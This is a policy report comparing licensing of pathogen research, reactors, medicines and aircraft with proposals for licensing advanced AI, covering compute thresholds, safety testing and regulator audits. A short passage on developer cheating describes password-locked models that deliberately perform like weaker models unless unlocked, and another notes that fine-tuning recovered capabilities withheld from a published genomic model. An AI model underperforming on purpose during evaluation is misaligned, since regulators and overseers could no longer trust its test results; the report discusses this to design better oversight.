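Deterrence is less effective on a researcher who sincerely misjudges the risk. She can still receive the same five-year penalty for failing to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results, so the cautious response is to report anything doubtful. That would catch more of the dangerous projects, but a review body with 90 days per case could spend most of its time on harmless ones.

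Scientists also object to what the policy stops. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks, and the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar fears among infectious-disease and biosafety experts. The weight of this objection depends on the experiment. Knowing which mutations cause drug resistance is clearly useful, but experts still disagree about what the ferret experiments added to preparations for a flu pandemic.

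### The Select Agent Program

Some work with pathogens in the United States does need something like a licence. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. It began in 1996, after a man with ties to white supremacist groups tried to obtain plague bacteria from a commercial collection. At first it covered only transfers of 42 agents. Laws passed after the anthrax letters barred certain people from possessing the agents and added registration and background checks, according to the National Academies.

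The programme's "registration" is a licence in the terms used here, because a laboratory has to wait for approval and submit to federal inspection. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release, and need separate permission for certain experiments.

| | Biosafety committees | 2026 gain-of-function policy | Select Agent Program |
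|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Recombinant or synthetic genetic material at an institution with NIH support | A listed outcome in federally funded life-science research | Possession, use or transfer of a listed agent |
| Who checks first | The institution's committee | The researcher | Federal officials |
| Main penalty | Loss of NIH funding | Loss of federal funding for up to five years | Prison, fines and loss of registration |
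| Laboratories with no federal money | Not covered | Encouraged to follow equivalent procedures | Covered |

The programme covers everyone because it regulates physical material. An inspector can count the vials of plague bacteria in a freezer. But the programme has no rules about publishing results, and it mostly doesn't cover unlisted pathogens. It is therefore a poor template for controlling ideas, though a good one for controlling data centres or stolen model weights if an authority can find them.

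Inspection can miss failures even when the regulated material is physical. In 2015 the US Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had sent live anthrax spores to nearly 200 laboratories over more than a decade. Dugway's staff believed that radiation had killed the spores, but the method didn't work reliably. The site was registered, and inspectors had visited it. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also criticised the inspection programme's independence, because the two departments that run the programme have their own laboratories, which it inspects.

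### How well has review worked?

By early 2023, five years after the health department adopted its framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens, the department's committee, the highest level of review, had examined only three projects. Perhaps few researchers propose such work, or perhaps the funders who decided what to forward were reading the definition narrowly. The Government Accountability Office found in January 2023 that the framework gave funders no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so the low count is not much evidence that the risk was low.

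A research project can pass local review without ever reaching federal review, as happened at Boston University in 2022. Researchers there combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus and tested the hybrid in mice. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiment. NIH officials later said that nobody had consulted them, and the university replied that it didn't need to because it had paid for the experiment itself. Both accounts could be true, since the duty to consult NIH depended on who funded the work.

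Outsiders have had little chance to judge the biosafety committees. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to post the minutes of all committee meetings held since 1 June 2025. Before then, people generally had to request the records to find out what a committee had discussed. The National Academies cite a 2015 *USA Today* investigation into universities and federal agencies that fought to keep laboratory failings secret.

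Accident reports give some information, because institutions must tell NIH about significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and about some exposures immediately. But a committee that encourages honest reporting will seem to have more accidents than one that discourages it. Without knowing how many accidents went unreported and how much work each laboratory did, one can't use the reports to rank committees or tell whether they are improving.

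NIH's own proposals suggest gaps in its current Guidelines. These cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory growing an unmodified pathogen can fall outside them, though many committees review such work anyway. A draft that NIH published in August 2026 would extend the rules to natural pathogens, toxins and prions. Institutions would also have to give a written assurance that they comply, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents the draft as a way to strengthen the committees while removing red tape for low-risk research. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Harvard Medical School's list still described the draft as under consideration in late November.

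These records don't include experiments that researchers redesigned or dropped because they knew a committee would ask about them. Those changes could be the main benefit of review or its main drawback, depending on the experiments. The evidence therefore suggests only that federal review stopped or changed few projects because few reached it. Nobody has good figures for its effect on the rest.

### Research without federal money

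The biggest gap in the rules, left deliberately, is research by people who never applied for a federal grant. An agency can attach conditions to its grants without a new law, but it can't use those conditions to stop this research. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that ending dangerous gain-of-function research by all US entities would require further legislation, and it leaves the matter to a working group.

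Federal money gives the government some influence over privately funded projects. A university with federal life-science grants has to check all its life-science research against the definitions, whoever funds it, and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main funder every year, but it doesn't have to stop the privately funded ones. A company with no federal grants is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and warned that not doing so could affect its eligibility for funding later.

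Oversight tied to government research grants leaves out a minority of pathogen research, since governments fund so much of it, but it would leave out nearly all of the most important AI work. The leading AI developers raise their money from investors and customers, so losing access to grants would hardly affect them. An AI rule modelled on the gain-of-function policy would therefore bind university laboratories but not OpenAI, unless the government attached it to something companies need, such as federal contracts.

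### From pathogens to biological AI models

Some AI models are dual-use in the sense that biologists use the term. Developers train them on genetic sequences, protein structures and similar data, much as they train chatbots on text. The models can then propose new sequences or predict what a mutation will do. They help design medicines and vaccines. A virologist could use one to guess which mutations would make H5N1 resistant to her drug, without growing any virus.

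Pannu and colleagues propose using biologists' existing categories of worrying experiments to decide which AI capabilities to test for. Before deployment, developers would test a model for capabilities that could make each type of experiment faster or easier. For example, if an experiment that helps a virus escape immunity needs review, so does a model's ability to design such a virus. Of the capabilities they listed as examples in 2025, scientists had fully demonstrated only one in the laboratory, the generation of viral variants that evade immunity.

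They would test for capabilities rather than knowledge of particular pathogens, for the same reason the government moved away from lists. A model that has learned general rules about how viruses infect cells could apply them to a virus that nobody has listed. They accept that lists are clear and easy to follow. Testers can check in an afternoon whether a model was trained on Ebola sequences, while establishing that its designs do what it predicts could take months of laboratory work, which might itself be dangerous gain-of-function research.

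Since nobody can test for everything, Pannu and colleagues would start with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. A toxin can kill many people but doesn't spread from one person to the next, so toxins wouldn't come first. This focus on pandemics departs from ordinary biosafety, which gives more attention to common accidents with limited consequences. The focus seems right for a scheme meant to justify restrictions on models, because the restrictions also burden researchers developing treatments.

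Governments have done little of this so far. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after developers had built genomic models above the threshold. The EU's AI Act excludes models used exclusively for scientific research. As of 2025, no outside body had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate such systems before release.

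The 2026 gain-of-function policy mostly does not restrict computational work. A researcher may use federal money to build a model, or to design a novel agent on a computer, unless the project involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once she proposes to make the agent. The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's warning, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, that AI could give malicious people new ways to synthesise pathogens.

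There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line there, since a sequence on a screen can't infect anyone and a ban on computational design would stop a great deal of useful work to prevent a few dangerous projects. But the H5N1 papers were also only information, and they caused the dispute that led to the 2012 policy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a rule about what federally funded scientists make in the laboratory won't apply to most of the people who can download them.

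Developers can try to keep dangerous abilities out of a model by controlling its training data. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its genomic model Evo 2 in 2025, it left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on them. The institute also published the weights, and researchers who gave the model some further training on human viruses recovered part of the missing ability. The omission therefore delays a competent misuser but does not stop one. A proposal published in *Science* in early 2026 would restrict access to the most dangerous data, sorting datasets into levels modelled on laboratory safety levels. This can work for new experimental results that only a few groups hold, but most known viral genomes have been in public databases for years.

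Managed access means the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model, and for what. Pannu and colleagues expect their evaluations to help limit access to the most concerning models while leaving others open. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, has worked on a scheme with stricter checks on users for riskier tools. However, a university laboratory that releases a model with a research paper may have nobody to vet applicants, and other scientists can't fully examine a model they can use only through a website.

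How much these restrictions would achieve depends on what stops people now. A 2025 trial gave novices access to chatbots for laboratory tasks. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the transcripts to find out why the chatbots hadn't helped more, and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may make fewer mistakes. The trial also tested chatbots with beginners, whereas a specialised biological model is more likely to help people who already have laboratory skills.

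A person using any model still has to turn the design into physical DNA, which most researchers order from a company. Governments can ask those companies to check orders for dangerous sequences. According to Harvard Medical School's summary of guidance that NIH issued in November 2026, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that adhere to the new national screening policy, starting on 13 July 2027. From 11 October 2027, the same rule will apply to benchtop machines that make DNA and RNA. The buyer's duty again depends on federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory could still choose a supplier that doesn't screen.

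## What can be learned from licensing reactors, medicines and aircraft?

Researchers can avoid many of the American rules on dangerous biology by not taking federal money, but US law requires a company to get permission to run a nuclear reactor, sell a new medicine or manufacture airliners, whoever is paying. People who want to license AI often point to these licensing systems. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying a process in which AI models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

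The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs without proving that they are safe. Many cancer drugs are poisonous, and the FDA approves them because the evidence suggests that patients would do worse without them.

### Reactors

The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the two-step process that most American reactors went through. The company first applies to the NRC for a construction permit, with a report that describes the design and the site, analyses hypothetical accidents and explains which features would prevent them or limit the damage. This is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. NRC staff check the report against the regulations, the independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also reviews it, and a three-member board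 holds a public hearing. To run the reactor, the company then needs an operating licence, for which it submits a second report on the final design and the emergency procedures.

A company could therefore spend billions on a reactor before learning whether the reactor would be allowed to operate. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined licence instead. The licence states in advance which inspections and tests the company must perform and which results count as a pass, and the NRC allows the reactor to start only after verifying those results.

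The NRC also stations inspectors full time at each operating plant, usually at least two. These resident inspectors can look at equipment and records without an appointment, so the NRC doesn't depend entirely on what the company chooses to report.

The system works partly because engineers can estimate the hazard. In an invented example, a plant loses its outside power once every 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails 1 time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail 1 time in 2,500, and the plant loses all power about once in 50,000 years. If something also disables both generators together in 1 of every 500 power cuts, the plant loses all power about once in 8,300 years, and five-sixths of the risk comes from the shared cause. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at once.

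Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment. It is central to Part 53, a licensing route that the NRC finalised in March 2026, but under the older routes it mostly supplements detailed rules (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*).

The NRC bills applicants by the hour, at $318 in the 2025 fiscal year, so applicants pay it more when a review is slow. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump suggested that the NRC's fees and long timelines served to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development". According to the order, the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two new ones had entered commercial operation since. Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the order set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions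 on keeping old ones running, with caps on hourly fees to enforce them. NRC officials expect reviews under Part 53 to meet the 18-month target and perhaps halve the cost of an application, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

But licensing explains only part of the delay. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, but the first of its two new reactors didn't enter service until 2023, and the pair cost more than $30 billion. Complying with the licence may have caused some of the construction delay, but deciding on the application within 18 months would have shortened the 15 years from application to service by less than three.

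The NRC also has to complete faster reviews with a smaller staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. In November the NRC published a rule that limits its advisory committee to reviews the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). It is hard to tell whether any of this makes reactors less safe, because serious accidents are so rare that the accident record won't show an effect for decades.

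### Medicines

American drug law grew out of a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common strep throat treatment after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts.

A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer handling the application, kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60-day period. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required companies to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

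The effect of a deadline for AI reviews would depend on what happens when the regulator misses it. Under the 1938 drug law, a medicine could be sold if the FDA did not act in time. If the NRC took more than 18 months to review a reactor application, it would lose some fees, but the reactor would still have no licence.

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal studies. It then tells the FDA what it wants to test on people and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. An institutional review board must also approve the trial. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people and looks for a tolerable dose. Phase 2 gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients. Phase 3 may involve thousands, and typically compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Each group is larger than the last, so a dangerous drug's harms should show up while only a few people are taking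 it.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, explains that the company and FDA staff agree on the trial's endpoints, the outcomes that will decide whether the drug has worked. If the endpoint is survival after five years, the company can't switch to a more favorable measure when the results arrive. After the trials, an FDA team takes 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve the drug. Monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale, because a rare side effect may not appear in trials of a few thousand people. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

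Drug trials can take as long as a decade, and estimates of the cost of bringing one drug to market, including failures, range from about $1 billion to well over $2 billion. The FDA's fee for reviewing an application with clinical data is small by comparison, at about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Such fees still matter to the FDA, since companies paid slightly more than half of its $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*.

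Slow drug approval also harms patients. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of beta blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients years after European ones, and cites estimates that the delay caused thousands of deaths a year. The FDA has a reason to be too cautious, because an official who approves a deadly drug may have to answer to Congress, while the people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that they were waiting. According to RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), the administration has proposed a faster notification route for some early trials because the FDA believes that its current process has helped push them to China and Australia.

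### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and its manufacture separately. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) defines a type certificate as approval of the design of the aircraft and all its parts, and a production certificate as approval to manufacture duplicates. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer must then supply instructions for keeping the type airworthy, and if a fault appears, the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

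Before testing starts, the FAA and the manufacturer settle which requirements apply. Large airliners must meet thousands, many of them concrete. For example, flight attendants must have an emergency way into the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. The manufacturer shows that it meets each requirement through analysis, ground tests and thousands of hours of flight, and the FAA's own pilots repeat some of the flights.

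Many requirements exist because something once went wrong. The FAA itself dates from the aftermath of a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can then change the rules for every manufacturer. *Certified Safe* credits this system with a remarkable record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. (In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people.)

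Certification can hold up a new aircraft for years. Boeing launched its 777X in 2013. In October 2025 it postponed the first delivery to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge, though engine faults and the pandemic caused some of the delay.

The FAA's certification service has about 1,400 employees and can't check everything itself, so it delegates many of the checks to engineers who work for the manufacturer but act on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft better than any official does, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

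### The Boeing 737 MAX

The safety record that *Certified Safe* cites leaves out 346 people who died abroad in an aircraft that the FAA had certified.

In 2011 Boeing decided to update its 737, an airliner from the 1960s, because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient rival. The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. It also wanted existing 737 pilots to fly the new model without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

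At first MCAS was a weak system for rare situations at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The revised version acted on a reading from a single sensor. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

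The FAA had left much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing. The FAA group responsible for pilot training didn't know that Boeing had changed MCAS to operate at low speeds, and agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS, which repeatedly forced the nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping the tail from moving and let the rest of the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157. The FAA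 grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had acted.

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA training group about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. (A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud.)

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS to the FAA. It also requires the FAA to approve individually the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them. The FAA may not delegate checks on novel safety-critical features until it has examined the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Congress later relaxed the law's requirement on cockpit alerts for two versions of the MAX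 that were still awaiting approval.

The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. A panel still blew out of a nearly new 737-9 MAX in January 2024, this time because of a manufacturing fault. Workers had not replaced the bolts that held the panel in place. The FAA grounded the affected aircraft within a day and later capped Boeing's production. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again.

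The specific failure behind the 737 MAX crashes was that Boeing made MCAS much more powerful after officials had first looked at it, and the people who could have insisted on training never learned of the change. Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes, since the FAA has delegated checks for decades and most of the aircraft it certifies fly safely. An AI developer could easily make a similar change, with or without meaning to, by training a model further after a regulator has tested it.

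### What would an AI model have to pass?

A trial of a blood pressure drug can measure the benefit and the harm separately. If a regulator applied the FDA's procedure to the flaw-finder, the AI model that finds weaknesses in software, the two measurements would be nearly the same, because defenders and attackers both want it to find as many flaws as possible. The regulator would have to measure something else, such as how often the model refuses to attack systems the user doesn't own and how easily a skilled tester can get around the refusals.

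AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024) found no consensus among experts on what efficacy would mean for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also warns that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year. It gives the example of training compute, which early rules used to decide which models to cover.

Carpenter and Ezell object to copying the FDA on the grounds that the harms from AI are too uncertain to have reliable probabilities. Existing regulators have far more evidence to work with. The FDA can consult a century of data on what drugs do to hearts and livers, and the FAA can cap the expected number of casualties from a commercial rocket launch at 0.0001. Carpenter and Ezell also worry about what they call the Lucretius problem, in which regulators assume that no future harm will be much worse than the worst they have seen.

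*Certified Safe* quotes their paper and concedes much of this, but still favours approval regulation. The challenges that it says could defeat the whole scheme include writing an adequate list of requirements and demonstrating that a model meets them. But it doubts that a regulator needs exact probabilities. The regulator could instead require a developer to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided that the remaining risk isn't clearly unacceptable.

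AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI lacks good tests partly because no regulator demands them. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who points out that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA's history offers some support for this. The agency began reviewing safety in 1938, before the randomised trial had become the standard way to test a drug, and Congress didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1962.

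Drug and aircraft regulators learned largely from disasters that killed tens or hundreds of people at a time. If the harms from AI come at a similar scale, a regulator could start with crude tests and improve them in the same way. But if the first serious failure could be far larger, crude tests might not prevent it, and there might be no chance to improve them afterwards. Mark and Scher make this second argument for acting in advance. It is a strong reason to want better tests, which would still have to be developed.

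### Models that change or escape

An AI model can gain abilities after approval through further training, new software tools or users finding better ways to prompt it, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same. Aviation has procedures for modified designs, but Boeing took about five years to develop the 737 MAX, while AI developers may update a model every few weeks.

*Certified Safe* would let a certified model stay in service during minor safety changes while the regulator repeats a sample of the tests. The regulator and the developer would also retest the model periodically, using the newest techniques for drawing out its abilities. That seems workable for one model, but the rules would need updating too. Power Magazine reports that an NRC rule has typically taken five to seven years to write. Between 2021 and late 2023, the number of weights AI researchers needed for a given score on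 a standard test fell from 280 billion to 7 billion. Mark and Scher support approval regulation but call slow American rule-making its largest legal obstacle.

AI models are also harder to recall than medicines or aircraft, because their weights can be copied. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, and they tracked down the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine. Aircraft are even easier to ground, because they need airports. A recall order can't retrieve stolen or published weights, which is one reason *Certified Safe* also recommends requiring approval before training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes borrowing the nuclear safety case for that step, so a developer would have to argue that the training run itself is acceptably safe, including against theft.

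Belfield also thinks the nuclear comparison is better than it looks, because training a frontier model requires scarce chips. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, while the materials and equipment that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Having so few chip suppliers might help an authority find out who is training a model. It doesn't help with a model that somebody has already copied, because running the flaw-finder takes far less computing than training it.

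AI Now calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and suggests asking which of the FDA's methods suit which parts of the AI industry. The phased trial looks like one of the easier methods to borrow. A developer that kept the weights to itself could give 50 vetted security teams access to the flaw-finder, then 1,000, and watch for misuse before opening it to the public.

### When the developer knows more than the regulator

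A regulator relies heavily on tests that the applicant runs, and the applicant may cheat. Volkswagen put software in 11 million diesel vehicles that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators found out in 2015 when an employee defied his supervisors and told them. An AI developer could do something similar. *Certified Safe* describes models with a "password lock", which perform like weaker models unless the user enters a password. It recommends giving the regulator full access to the model, so that the regulator can repeat any experiment, and protecting employees who report violations.

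AI is easier to check than a drug in one respect, because a regulator with access to the flaw-finder could repeat many of the developer's tests in days, while repeating a clinical trial takes years and thousands of patients. The regulator would still need people who understood the results, and only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, according to *Certified Safe*. The paper suggests that a small number of applications and the use of outside consultants might make up for this shortage.

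A regulator that knows less than the applicant can also refuse a good product, or refuse one for political reasons. Drug companies and aircraft makers can at least demand an explanation for a refusal and challenge it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this comparison in July 2026 when it criticised the White House's ad hoc restrictions on AI models. It argued that even under a prescriptive vetting system set up by Congress, regulators would have to publish their reasons and let companies appeal.

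Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug companies have a reason to be honest with their regulator. The companies earn most from their newest products, partly because patents expire, so they need the regulator's goodwill for future approvals. *Certified Safe* expects the same of AI developers, whose models fall behind within a year or so, and suggests that Boeing may have been more willing to mislead the FAA because it seeks approval for new designs so rarely. The argument is plausible for ordinary releases but weaker for a company that thinks its next model will be valuable enough to make later approvals unimportant, especially if its own engineers can use the model without a release.

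## How would a licensing system for advanced AI work?

Some proposals for licensing advanced AI describe each step a model would go through. They follow the pattern of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which proposed that the government set safety standards, developers register and report, and an authority enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Developers would assess a model's risks before deploying it, let outsiders examine it, and keep monitoring it for new dangers afterwards.

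Later proposals give more detail about the steps. *Certified Safe* describes a Federal AI Administration and divides a model's life into five phases, with checkpoints that the developer can't pass without the agency's approval. Belfield expects requirements to tighten gradually, with companies first notifying the government of large training runs, later submitting risk assessments, and perhaps eventually needing approval. By contrast, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026, has binding standards and government examiners but doesn't generally require developers to wait for permission.

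Suppose the fictional company that made the flaw-finder wants to build a much larger successor. The new model will have 1 trillion active parameters, the weights it uses to process each piece of text. It will learn from 50 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

### Who needs a licence?

Most proposals start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A rule of thumb gives the figure in advance:

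operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Some models contain many more parameters than they use on any one token, so only the active ones count.

The table compares the successor with a smaller model that has 200 billion active parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes slightly more than the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield gives for GPT-4.

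| Training run | Operations | Against a threshold of 10²⁵ | Against a threshold of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 times over | Under, at 24% |
| 1 trillion parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁶ | 30 times over | 3 times over |

The EU's AI Act uses the lower threshold, 10²⁵, while *Certified Safe* and ARI use the higher one. All three would therefore cover the successor, but only the AI Act would cover the smaller model.

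Compute is only a proxy for danger, but it is a popular trigger for licensing because a company knows how much it will use before training starts. Belfield admits that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but a model's capabilities often aren't clear until after training, when somebody may already have stolen it.

A compute threshold becomes less effective over time because developers need less computing to reach the same ability. Ball expected costs to fall tenfold in a year. If the computing needed fell as quickly, a rival could match the successor a year later with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and would need no licence at the higher threshold. *Certified Safe* rates this among its most serious problems, and ARI would require the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle.

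Whether the regulator should raise or lower the licensing threshold over time depends on where the danger comes from. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it still covers only a few frontier systems. That makes sense if the danger comes from the newest systems. But if it comes from a particular ability, such as hacking into hospitals, the threshold has to fall as that ability gets cheaper to develop, and each reduction will require more developers, including smaller ones, to get a license.

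Training compute also leaves out improvements made after training. *Certified Safe* gives the example of prompting a model to reason in steps, known as chain-of-thought prompting, which improved every sufficiently capable model at once without further training. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model's total won't include the compute used to train the large one. The total also doesn't show what a model has learned. A modest model trained on software flaws could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on novels. *Certified Safe* would let the agency cover models below the threshold if they had novel features, and apply the threshold flexibly to training runs planned just under it.

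The developer's size is another possible trigger. ARI combines it with compute, covering developers that have started training a model of at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, so any developer that can meet the compute threshold also meets the spending threshold. If the price of computing halves, the run costs $69 million, and a developer that trained nothing else that year is exempt. The spending threshold will therefore exempt more small developers as computing gets cheaper, including some with models as large as today's biggest.

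Capability tests come closest to measuring what an authority cares about, and ARI wants the regulator to move to a definition based on them in time. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A capability trigger works well for deciding whether the flaw-finder's successor may go on sale, but to decide whether the company may train it, the authority would have to rely on forecasts or on tests of the earlier model. Compute seems good enough for deciding who must notify the authority, since a developer flagged by mistake only has to fill in a form, but it is a much cruder basis for deciding who has to stop and wait.

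### Notice and application

*Certified Safe* proposes that a company first discuss its design informally with the agency and then report how much compute it plans to use. The agency would drop most projects from review at this point because they are too small.

A company could report a lower number. *Certified Safe* considers this one of the easier problems, partly because few data centres can handle such a run and the law already required them to report their location and capacity. That requirement came from President Biden's 2023 order, which is no longer in force, so a licensing law would have to restore it. The requirement covered computer clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would train the successor in 87 days. A cluster a quarter as fast could finish within a year without having to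 be reported.

Cloud companies could also verify who their customers are, so that a developer couldn't train half a model with one supplier and half with another. Belfield describes another check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the content of the work.

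The company then applies for permission to train the model. *Certified Safe* proposes that a board of agency officials and independent experts review the application. The company must describe the model, its data and its intended use, set out a timetable, explain its safety measures and show that its data centre is secure. It must also predict how well the model will perform at several checkpoints during training. For instance, it might predict that a third of the way through training, the model will find 20 to 30% of the flaws in a standard collection.

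The agency can check these predictions before the model is finished. A company that overestimates its model's capabilities has to pay for security it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them risks a pause when the real results come in. If the successor already matched the best models in the world a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly, the board could halt the run.

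The scheme works best when abilities improve smoothly. Researchers can forecast a model's general performance from its compute and data fairly well, but *Certified Safe* concedes that these forecasts may miss a new ability that appears suddenly. The checkpoints are therefore more valuable than the forecasts, because a test during training can reveal an ability that nobody predicted.

Security requirements are easier to specify but may be hard to meet. Belfield uses a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. Level three should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level five is meant to protect against states. No AI company met level three in 2024. If an authority had required it that year, every frontier developer would have had to stop until its security improved. This may be what a licence is for, or it may be a reason not to require one.

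### Testing and the decision

In *Certified Safe*, the agency and the company use the months of training to settle the requirements the model will have to meet. The agency leads the writing of the requirements, and the company plans an experiment to test each one. Requirements depend on the intended use, so a model that only trusted employees will use may face fewer requirements about bias than one for the public. One requirement for the successor might be that it refuses at least 99% of requests to attack systems the user doesn't control.

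The company then runs the experiments, in an isolated environment if they could be dangerous. The agency repeats a sample of them, preferably without telling the company which ones it has chosen. If the company faked 5 of 100 experiments, repeating 10 at random would give the agency a 42% chance of picking at least one fake, and repeating 37 would raise that to 91%. The agency could also develop private tests, which a company can't prepare for.

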